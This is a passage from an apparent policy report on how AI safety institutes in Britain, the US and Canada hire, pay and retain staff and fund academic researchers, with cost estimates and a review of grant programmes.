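Some federal rules still apply. NIST reads only the first two pages of a CV. Every candidate for the February job, even one with a new PhD, must show a year of specialised experience, although unpaid work counts. NIST's own pay system lets it reward good performance and offer more than many agencies would, but the salary cannot exceed $197,200.

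The job is also insecure. An appointment can last up to four years without another competition, and NIST may require a one-year trial period first. When that year ends, the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The centre could therefore lose a good scientist because a manager forgot the form. The agency can also consider its own needs, so even excellent work may not be enough to keep the job.

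Candidates have a recent reason to take the risk of dismissal seriously. In February 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly planning to dismiss NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. Fortune (2025) reported that this could affect up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, or 15%. The AI institute was little more than a year old, so it had an unusually large share of recent hires. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as already gutted, and Lawfare warned that the country was about to lose people who had helped build its lead in AI. Despite the early reports of its end, the institute survived and went on to test dozens of models. But a plan to fire new staff first can deter applicants even if most staff keep their jobs.

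Federal agencies can also use excepted appointments, which fall outside the normal competitive process, so they can often fill specialist jobs faster. But employees may have weaker protection against dismissal and may find it harder to move into a permanent federal job.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, prefers "tours of duty", in which talented people work for the government for a few years and then leave. FedScoop reports that he told Congress the centre needed more resources to recruit them because they could easily earn more in the private sector. The government already has such a scheme, the US Tech Force. MeriTalk's *NASA, OPM Kick Off Drive for Top Technologists* says the scheme aims to hire about 1,000 people at $150,000 to $200,000 for two-year terms in various agencies. NASA (2026) allows longer terms for the engineers it recruits this way.

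The Tech Force mostly looks for people early in their careers, and a tour suits them best. They have less equity to lose, and two years in government may help them get their next job. A tour works less well for the person who designs the centre's tests, who needs to stay long enough to learn which ones fail. A sensible centre would have a permanent core of experienced staff and use tours for the rest.

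In March, CAISI was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). By 30 September, all six of its teams had stopped hiring. NIST doesn't give a reason. The centre has little money and no permanent head, and the Associated Press reports that staff have left, without saying how many. Faster hiring rules won't help until someone has the money and authority to hire.

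### Why people take the job

In its job adverts, AISI offers recruits early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, direct contact with the prime minister's office and chances to publish. It also promises freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", which would appeal to someone who has spent years preparing models for release. The adverts show what AISI thinks will attract people, which may differ from what attracted the staff it hired.

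The Indian Express reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, though it doesn't say how many. It also describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a team that recently broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Few companies would let someone his age lead attacks on their competitors' models, so responsibility may be an attraction that AISI undersells.

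Some people will give up a large sum in equity because of their views on AI. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic over safety concerns two months before any of his equity would have vested. His case is weaker evidence about recruitment, because a person can leave a company without wanting to work for a government.

Universities offer a useful comparison because they also pay less than companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many top industry researchers have looked for university posts to get more freedom in their research, but the federation gives no numbers. *AI faculty search underway* (2026) reports that Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) had over 500 applicants for more than 30 posts, or about 16 for each. But the search includes subjects such as art and medical imaging, and WashU doesn't say how many applicants came from AI companies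 or would have had an offer from one.

The chance to publish seems to matter to many researchers, since other employers judge them by their published work, but an institute can lose this attraction quickly. In December 2025 NIST told applicants that the American centre's projects included research papers for publication. Six months later the centre was reportedly banned from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban in June 2026 (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre still lists peer-reviewed papers among one team's tasks, but a candidate would be wise to ask who can block their publication.

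Neither institute seems to have published a survey of why people accepted or declined its job offers. Answers from those who declined would be more informative, because everyone who joined found the pay acceptable. AISI could ask both groups the same few questions and publish the totals each year at almost no cost.

### Staff with ties to AI companies

An institute has good reason to hire people who have worked at a frontier developer, because they know how its models and safeguards work. But they may still own shares in the company, and they may hope to return to it.

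Selling shares in an AI company removes the clearest conflict of interest, but it can cost the holder more than any government salary could make up. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all", he said. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Indian Express. A $10,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth $2.25 million at the second, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since.

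US federal law generally makes it a crime for government employees to work on a matter that would affect their own finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. The American centre's staff must also file a confidential list of their financial interests within 30 days of starting, and every year after. An ethics official can use the list to spot conflicts, but it doesn't help an employee who owns private shares and can't find a buyer. The Federation of American Scientists mentions equity as one of the obstacles to hiring top researchers.

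The alternative to selling is recusal, which means staying out of decisions about the company. US ethics rules usually require this for about a year after someone leaves an employer, even if they own no shares in it. Recusal works fairly well for a junior tester, who can work on Google's models while a colleague takes Anthropic's, but badly for the head of a small institute. There are only a few frontier developers, so a director who can't discuss one of them will miss much of the job.

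Recruits also need to know that following the rules will protect them. When the White House removed the American centre's new director after four days, a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). If his time at Anthropic was the problem, a written rule would have let him know before he accepted the job. Other researchers at AI companies now have to guess whether the government will hold their last employer against them.

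Conflicts of interest involving future employers are harder to manage than those involving past ones. A tester who wants a job at OpenAI next year might assess its model too favorably, or exaggerate a weakness to show off their skill in finding it. Tours of duty make this worse, because everyone on a tour will soon be looking for work and AI companies pay best.

US law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they handled, but it doesn't generally stop an ordinary tester from joining that company the next day. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can impose a waiting period or other conditions on civil servants who leave for a company in their field. A long wait would protect the institute but deter applicants, since a year without company pay could cost a senior researcher almost $1 million.

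A better rule for most staff would require them to tell the institute as soon as they start talking to a developer about a job, and to stop testing that developer's models immediately. The institute could reserve waiting periods for the few people who know other companies' secrets, and pay them while they wait. Six months at AISI's top salary costs £72,500 a person, so the institute could afford this for ten leavers a year.

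### Does an institute have to match company pay?

AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at a small fraction of what companies pay, so an institute evidently doesn't have to match company salaries to build a team. The team also seems to be good, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

A more careful version of the claim is that an institute can hire good researchers cheaply but has to pay company rates for the best. This is harder to test, because nobody can know how much better AISI would be with the people who never applied. Pay seems to matter to some extent, since AISI wouldn't need an allowance that nearly doubles some salaries if ordinary civil service pay were enough.

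The American centre's top salary of $197,200 is almost the same as AISI's, at about $194,000, but the centre is much smaller and has stopped hiring. The total budget, the citizenship rule, the trial year and the turmoil among its leaders are all more likely causes of that difference than salary. The comparison is rough because American researchers probably give up more than British ones when they turn down a company job, though AISI also recruits Americans.

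Matching would also be very expensive. If half of 100 technical staff earned $394,000 and the other half $986,000, their pay would come to $69 million a year. Putting all 100 on AISI's top salary, with pensions, would cost about $22 million. If a government did match company pay, companies could raise their offers again, and they have far more money.

The American centre would gain more from secure jobs, a permanent head and a promise that its scientists can publish. It makes sense for AISI to try higher pay where a departure would do the most damage. Giving its 20 hardest-to-replace researchers an extra £50,000 each would cost £1 million a year, plus tax. They would still earn far less than at a company. But if they stayed noticeably longer than similar colleagues who didn't get the raise, AISI would know that a partial raise was worth the money.

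## Funding academic talent

When an institute hires a professor full-time, the professor's department loses a teacher and a supervisor of doctoral students, some of whom might later have joined the institute. An institute that hires many professors this way may run short of recruits a few years later. Governments can reduce this risk by paying researchers to stay at their universities, or by having them work at the institute for only part of the week.

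### Researchers who leave universities

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) has the most detailed evidence on professors moving to industry. Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn profiles for tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities, and found 211 who had joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. A third of the 211 kept a university post. The true number is probably higher, because when Gofman and Jin checked four universities, their LinkedIn search had found an average of only 71% of the AI professors there.

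Gofman and Jin also found that when more tenured professors had left four to six years before a class graduated, fewer students in that class founded AI companies, and those who did raised less money. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures was associated with a drop of nearly 5% in the number of founders and 20% in early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because those students had already learned from the professors who left.

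Start-ups are a poor measure of research on AI safety, but the delay probably matters for an institute too. If it hired a department's best teachers this year, the graduates it interviewed next year would be just as good, and the damage might not show until the early 2030s.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) used bibliometric data to show a growing net flow of researchers from universities to industry, mostly from elite institutions to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers who worked in deep learning or had more citations were more likely to move. Their citations rose at first, but the gain shrank as they spent longer in industry.

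A newer and much larger study, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau job records. The share working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of university researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 it reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of leavers had not returned within five years. Leavers earned 63% more and published about 64% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they miss the most recent competition for staff.

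Many researchers go before they ever become professors. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer science researchers through their publications and online professional profiles. Three years after their PhDs, 61% were working in academia in 2005 but only 47% in 2020. (Klyman and colleagues give a more lopsided figure for AI alone, with nearly 70% of new PhDs going to industry in 2020.)

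Miserocchi and colleagues also compared first-time authors who had a paper accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, and the effect was largest for students and postdocs. The paper has not been peer reviewed. If its findings are right, funders that focus on keeping famous professors are neglecting the people companies find easiest to recruit.

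None of these studies measures moves to government. Gofman and Jin counted only professors who joined or founded companies. Akcigit and colleagues put every employer outside higher education under "industry", so they can't distinguish a move to a government laboratory from a move to Google or a hospital. The claim that institutes weaken university departments is therefore an inference from what happens when companies hire.

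It is still reasonable to worry that safety institutes will draw professors away from universities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *The Alignment Project* that its technical staff of over 100 include senior people from the University of Oxford. That staff is small for a whole country, but the average university in Gofman and Jin's study had only seven AI professors, so losing one would remove 14% of them. AISI also pays less than companies do, so the professors who accept its offers probably care less about money than most and might otherwise have stayed at a university.

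### Ways to pay an academic

The table shows the usual terms of each kind of support, though a contract can change most of them.

| Support | Employer | Who pays | Usual length | Effect on teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | University | Funder, often with a university contribution | 1–3 years | Small |
| Doctoral studentship | Often none, as the student gets a stipend | Funder | 3–4 years in Britain, longer in the US | More students to supervise, but also more people to run classes |
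| Postdoctoral fellowship | University | Funder | 2–3 years | Small |
| Endowed chair | University | Income from an invested donation | Permanent | Adds or keeps a teacher |
| Salary supplement | University | Funder, on top of the normal salary | About 5 years | Keeps a teacher who might have left |
| Bought-out teaching | University | Funder pays for a replacement | A term to a few years | Students get a different teacher |
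| Secondment | University | Institute repays some or all of the salary | Months to 2 years | Falls while the person is away |
| Joint appointment | University and institute | Both | Several years or permanent | Falls by the institute's share |
| Compute grant | Nobody | Funder or company | About a year | None directly |

A project grant is the quickest way to get an academic to work on a particular question. It usually pays a postdoc to do most of the work and leaves the professor's own salary unchanged, so it does little to compete with an offer from a company. When the money runs out, the postdoc has to find another job.

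Studentships add the most people for the money. Students are free to go wherever they like afterwards, which helps an institute that wants to hire them but makes it harder for a university to keep them. Postdoctoral fellowships reach researchers when many are deciding whether to stay in academia. A fellowship awarded to the researcher rather than to a professor's project gives them more independence, which companies may find harder to offer than money.

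Endowed chairs keep senior people longest but tie up a lot of capital. If a professor costs £200,000 a year and the university can safely spend 4% of an endowment annually, one permanent chair needs £5 million. A salary supplement costs much less because the university keeps paying the normal salary. Canada's national AI chairs scheme gives selected researchers several years of dedicated funding on top of their university posts.

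Buying out teaching costs less than either, since the funder pays only for someone to take the professor's classes. It suits a professor who needs six months to finish a difficult project. A permanent buyout would recreate the problem it was meant to solve, because undergraduates would seldom meet the expert whose name attracted them. The professor should at least keep supervising doctoral students.

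Compute grants don't pay salaries, but they can make a university job more attractive to people who would otherwise leave to get access to chips. They also help students, who have no budget of their own. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new centre at the US foundation will widen researchers' access to computing power.

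### One day a week at the institute

Suppose a professor teaches two courses, supervises five doctoral students and is one of a department's seven AI professors. If the institute hires this person full-time, the department has to find someone else to teach both courses and supervise all five students. If the institute borrows the professor for one day a week, the department loses less than 3% of its AI professors' time, rather than 14%, and all five students can keep their supervisor.

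If a professor costs £200,000 a year, the institute would pay the university £40,000 a year for about 45 days of the professor's work. That money could cover some replacement teaching.

Five secondments of this kind give the institute the equivalent of one full-time researcher and take the same amount of time from the universities. No department loses a whole professor, and the institute gets five specialists instead of one, but it also has to vet all five and keep them up to date.

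A professor seconded for one day a week is of little use in an urgent test. If a developer offers access for ten working days, the professor will be there for two of them. The contract should therefore let the professor save up days and work them in blocks. Forty-five days is nine working weeks, enough for a summer project or several short tests.

Full-time secondments are better for leading a programme. In 2024 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, joined AISI on secondment to run its first grants, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The university temporarily loses the researcher but has a good chance of getting them back with knowledge few academics have.

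The American version uses the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow a university employee, full-time or part-time, for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The professor can stay on the university's payroll while the agency repays an agreed share, so the federal salary cap matters less than for a direct hire. Federal ethics rules still apply. The National Science Foundation has long used these assignments to bring in academics who help it choose grants. They could also bring experts into the American centre, which has stopped hiring, without creating permanent posts, but they would still need funding.

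A lasting joint appointment lets a researcher plan several years of work at both a university and a safety institute. Christopher Summerfield's posts at Oxford and AISI helped to produce the persuasion studies. The risk is that each half-time job grows into a full-time one. The contract should specify how many days belong to each employer, who pays the pension, and whether the university will count secret work toward promotion.

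Many AI academics already hold a second job. Akcigit and colleagues found that more of them did so after 2017 than before, and that the second job provided a growing share of their income. A part-time post at an institute would give some of them a public-sector alternative to working for a company.

### AISI's grants

AISI has run three grant programmes, and Canada has its own through the research organisation CIFAR.

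| Programme | Total money | Each grant | Length | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 12 months | Over 300 | 20 |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000–£200,000 | Depends on the project | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000–£1 million | Depends on the project | Over 800 | 60 |
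| CIFAR Catalyst Grants, 2025 | C$1 million | C$100,000 | 1 year | Not stated | 10 |
| CIFAR alignment grants, 2026 | C$660,000 for the first year | C$165,000 | 1 year, perhaps 2 | Not stated | 4 |

The Systemic Safety Grants, announced in May 2024, funded research on how society can cope with AI rather than on the models themselves. *Strengthening AI resilience*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. Fewer than 7% of applicants got a grant. The projects include training union members to recognise AI risks, studying how judges might use AI agents, and testing whether a model can work out where someone took a photograph.

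The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists only the first 20 projects. At no more than £200,000 each, these grants total at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million. *AI Safety Institute*, a notice to applicants from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, describes AISI's plan for a second phase with larger awards.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profits worldwide. It covers subjects closer to AISI's own testing, such as cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. An AISI researcher helps each shortlisted applicant finish the proposal. The fund has £5 million and awards grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects.

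AISI has published two different sets of terms for this fund. On its website, it promises a first answer within two to four weeks, a decision within four weeks of the full application, and monthly payments in arrears. The official call, the UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), allows 12 weeks for each stage and states that payment normally comes only when the project ends. A large university can wait a year for £200,000, but a small non-profit may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

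The Alignment Project is much larger. Its funders include AISI, the Canadian and Australian institutes, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced 60 awards. The average award would be £450,000 if the projects receive all of that money. Some projects also get computing resources, and DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available.

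According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, over 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 reached the final stage. The 60 winners include economists at Yale and MIT who are working out what rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

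The process was fast for public research funding, with a little over five months between the deadline on 10 September 2025 and the awards on 20 February 2026. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) allowed one week to assess the first-stage applications. That is very little time for over 800 applications, and hurried readers tend to miss unusual ideas from unknown applicants.

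Continuity has been worse. In February AISI said the next round would open in summer 2026. The project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had kept a postdoc on in the hope of applying would have had to find other money.

### Canada's programme

Canada gives a larger share of its institute's money to outside researchers than Britain does. CIFAR confirms that the research programme it runs receives C$27 million from the government. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reports a five-year budget of C$50 million, so the programme receives just over half if both sums come from the same budget.

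*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that in 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects involving more than 55 experts. At that rate, CIFAR would spend C$12 million in five years. To spend the full C$27 million in that time, it would have to average C$5.4 million a year.

The first ten projects each received a Catalyst Grant of C$100,000. Brooks (2025) says in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each grant would support up to two postdocs for a year. If there are two, each gets at most C$50,000 and nothing is left for equipment, so universities or other grants probably have to pay part of the cost.

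In February 2026 CIFAR added four projects as part of the Alignment Project. Three of the project leaders already hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This combination seems good because the chair gives a researcher security and the smaller grant pays for work on a new question. One of the three, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, will study how to estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to show. An institute with time for only a few hundred runs needs such a method.

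Neither the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) nor CIFAR seems to have published an independent evaluation of what its grants achieved. CIFAR's annual review counts projects, experts and dollars. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines success mainly by whether the first phase finds good directions for larger grants and builds a shared understanding of the subject. None of these measures would show whether a grant kept anyone at a university.

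AISI could estimate fairly cheaply what its grants changed by following the applicants it turned down. The Alignment Project rejected 41 of its finalists and the Systemic Safety Grants rejected 62. AISI could compare their careers and publications with those of winners who had similar scores, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected authors.

### What £10 million would buy

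Suppose that a government has £10 million to spend on academic researchers over five years. The example uses assumed round costs for a British university:

- A doctoral student costs £35,000 a year for four years. This covers the stipend, fees, travel and a little computing.
- A postdoc costs £100,000 a year, including pension and a share of the university's buildings and administration.
- A professor costs £200,000 a year on the same basis.

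The table compares three ways to divide the money. Each spends between £9.9 million and £9.94 million.

| Plan | People | Researcher-years | People trained | First useful results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students only | 71 students for 4 years | 284 | 71 PhDs | Second or third year |
| Postdocs only | 33 postdocs for 3 years | 99 | 33 postdocs | Within about a year |
| Mixture | 4 professors for 5 years, 10 postdocs for 3 and 21 students for 4 | 134 | 21 PhDs and 10 postdocs | Within about a year |

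Students provide nearly three times as many researcher-years as postdocs, but new students are still learning how to do research. Funding only students produces more research if they average more than 35% of a postdoc's yearly output, which is plausible over a whole doctorate but very unlikely in the first year.

The students-only plan also leaves out the cost of supervisors, whom universities have to pay. If each professor can take on five extra students, 71 students need 14 professors, and a country already short of AI professors may not have that many to spare. The mixture costs more per person trained because it pays for four professors, but they can supervise its 21 students, and its postdocs produce early results. It is probably the best choice for a country with few experts in the subject, while one with plenty of willing supervisors should spend more on students.

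Many of those trained will leave academia. If they follow the pattern that Miserocchi and colleagues found for 2020, about 33 of the 71 new PhDs will still be in academia three years after graduating. Some of the other 38 may work for an institute or on a company's safety team, so the public would still benefit from the funding. Requiring them by contract to stay in academia might deter good students.

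The government could instead use the £10 million to keep existing professors. Supplements of £50,000 a year would cover 40 professors for five years, but most would have stayed anyway. If they would otherwise leave at the 3.4% a year that Akcigit and colleagues found, preventing every departure would save at most about 20 years of professors' work over the five years. At the 6.6% rate for researchers under 40, it would save up to 36 years. Hiring ten new professors for the same money would add 50 years, as long as they didn't all come from other universities.

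Supplements are much more effective when they go to people who are about to leave. If half of the 40 would otherwise have left immediately, the money would save 100 years of work. But universities can't easily tell who is serious about leaving, and requiring a rival offer encourages professors to get one. A small fund for a few hard-to-replace teachers is easier to defend than a pay rise for everyone in AI.

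### What goes wrong with grants

Most of the British and Canadian grants are too short for a doctorate. A professor with 12 months of funding can hire a postdoc or pay someone already there, but can't responsibly take on a student who needs four years. Funders should offer separate studentships and set aside the money for the whole degree at the start, so that a student can finish even if the programme closes. Postdoc grants could last two years, with a decision on renewal six months before they end.

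A large award to a group of universities can provide more stability. The US institute TRAILS, which links four universities, has $20 million from the National Science Foundation and NIST. Ventsias (2026), in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*, reports that TRAILS recently gave five projects between $40,000 and $160,000 each to produce early results that would help them compete for larger grants. Seed grants let researchers try an idea cheaply, but the scheme works only if somebody offers the larger grants.

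Funders and universities often argue about overheads. British universities calculate a project's "full economic cost" by adding overheads such as offices, electricity and administrators to the cost of its researchers. Public funders often pay 80% of this, and AISI's rules for the Systemic Safety Grants set the same rate for subcontractors. A funder paying 80% in the £10 million example could afford 41 postdocs instead of 33, but their universities would have to find about £2.5 million, which is harder for poorer universities. The simplest remedy is to pay the full cost and support fewer people, while asking universities to show how they spend the overheads.

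A grant also may not include the computing or model access that a project needs. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a rented chip, running eight chips all year costs about £157,000, which would use up most of a £200,000 grant before salaries. AISI decides case by case whether Challenge Fund projects also get computing. A researcher who wants to study a closed model in depth has to persuade its developer as well as the funder. A better application form would let researchers request money, chips and model access together, and the institute would approve all three or explain which one it couldn't provide.

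A few universities tend to win much of the money. Oxford, Edinburgh and King's College London took part in eight of the 20 Systemic Safety projects, though Coventry, Ulster and East Anglia also got grants. In June 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported a much more concentrated award. Concentration can be justified because strong groups have the supervisors and equipment, and Jurowetzki found that elite universities were losing the most people. But it makes the country's research depend on a few departments, whose staff companies can then hire away.

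Funders could reserve some grants for groups that have never had one, and hide applicants' names in the first round. AISI's rules for the Systemic Safety Grants allowed some random selection at the shortlisting stage. A lottery among proposals that reviewers consider about equally good would keep them from favoring famous applicants in close cases. It would also make an evaluation of the grants' effects more reliable, because only chance would separate some funded applicants from unfunded ones.

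Grants, like joint projects, can steer academics towards the funder's priorities. AISI makes the final decision on Systemic Safety Grants and helps applicants shape their proposals in its other two programmes. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that Canada's programme would initially concentrate on known and emerging risks rather than a longer-term threat to human survival. AISI's help probably improves many proposals, but an academic who thinks its whole approach is wrong would have little reason to apply.

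This worry is stronger when the money comes from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and the research could show that OpenAI's methods don't work. The UK government presented the contribution as a way to build public confidence in AI, which is a different aim from finding faults in it. Companies should be free to contribute, but only to a common pool, and they should have no vote on which projects it funds. An independent panel should make the awards, and the institute should publish its reasons if it overrules the panel. The institute should also reserve perhaps a fifth of the money for questions that nobody at the institute or the companies has asked.
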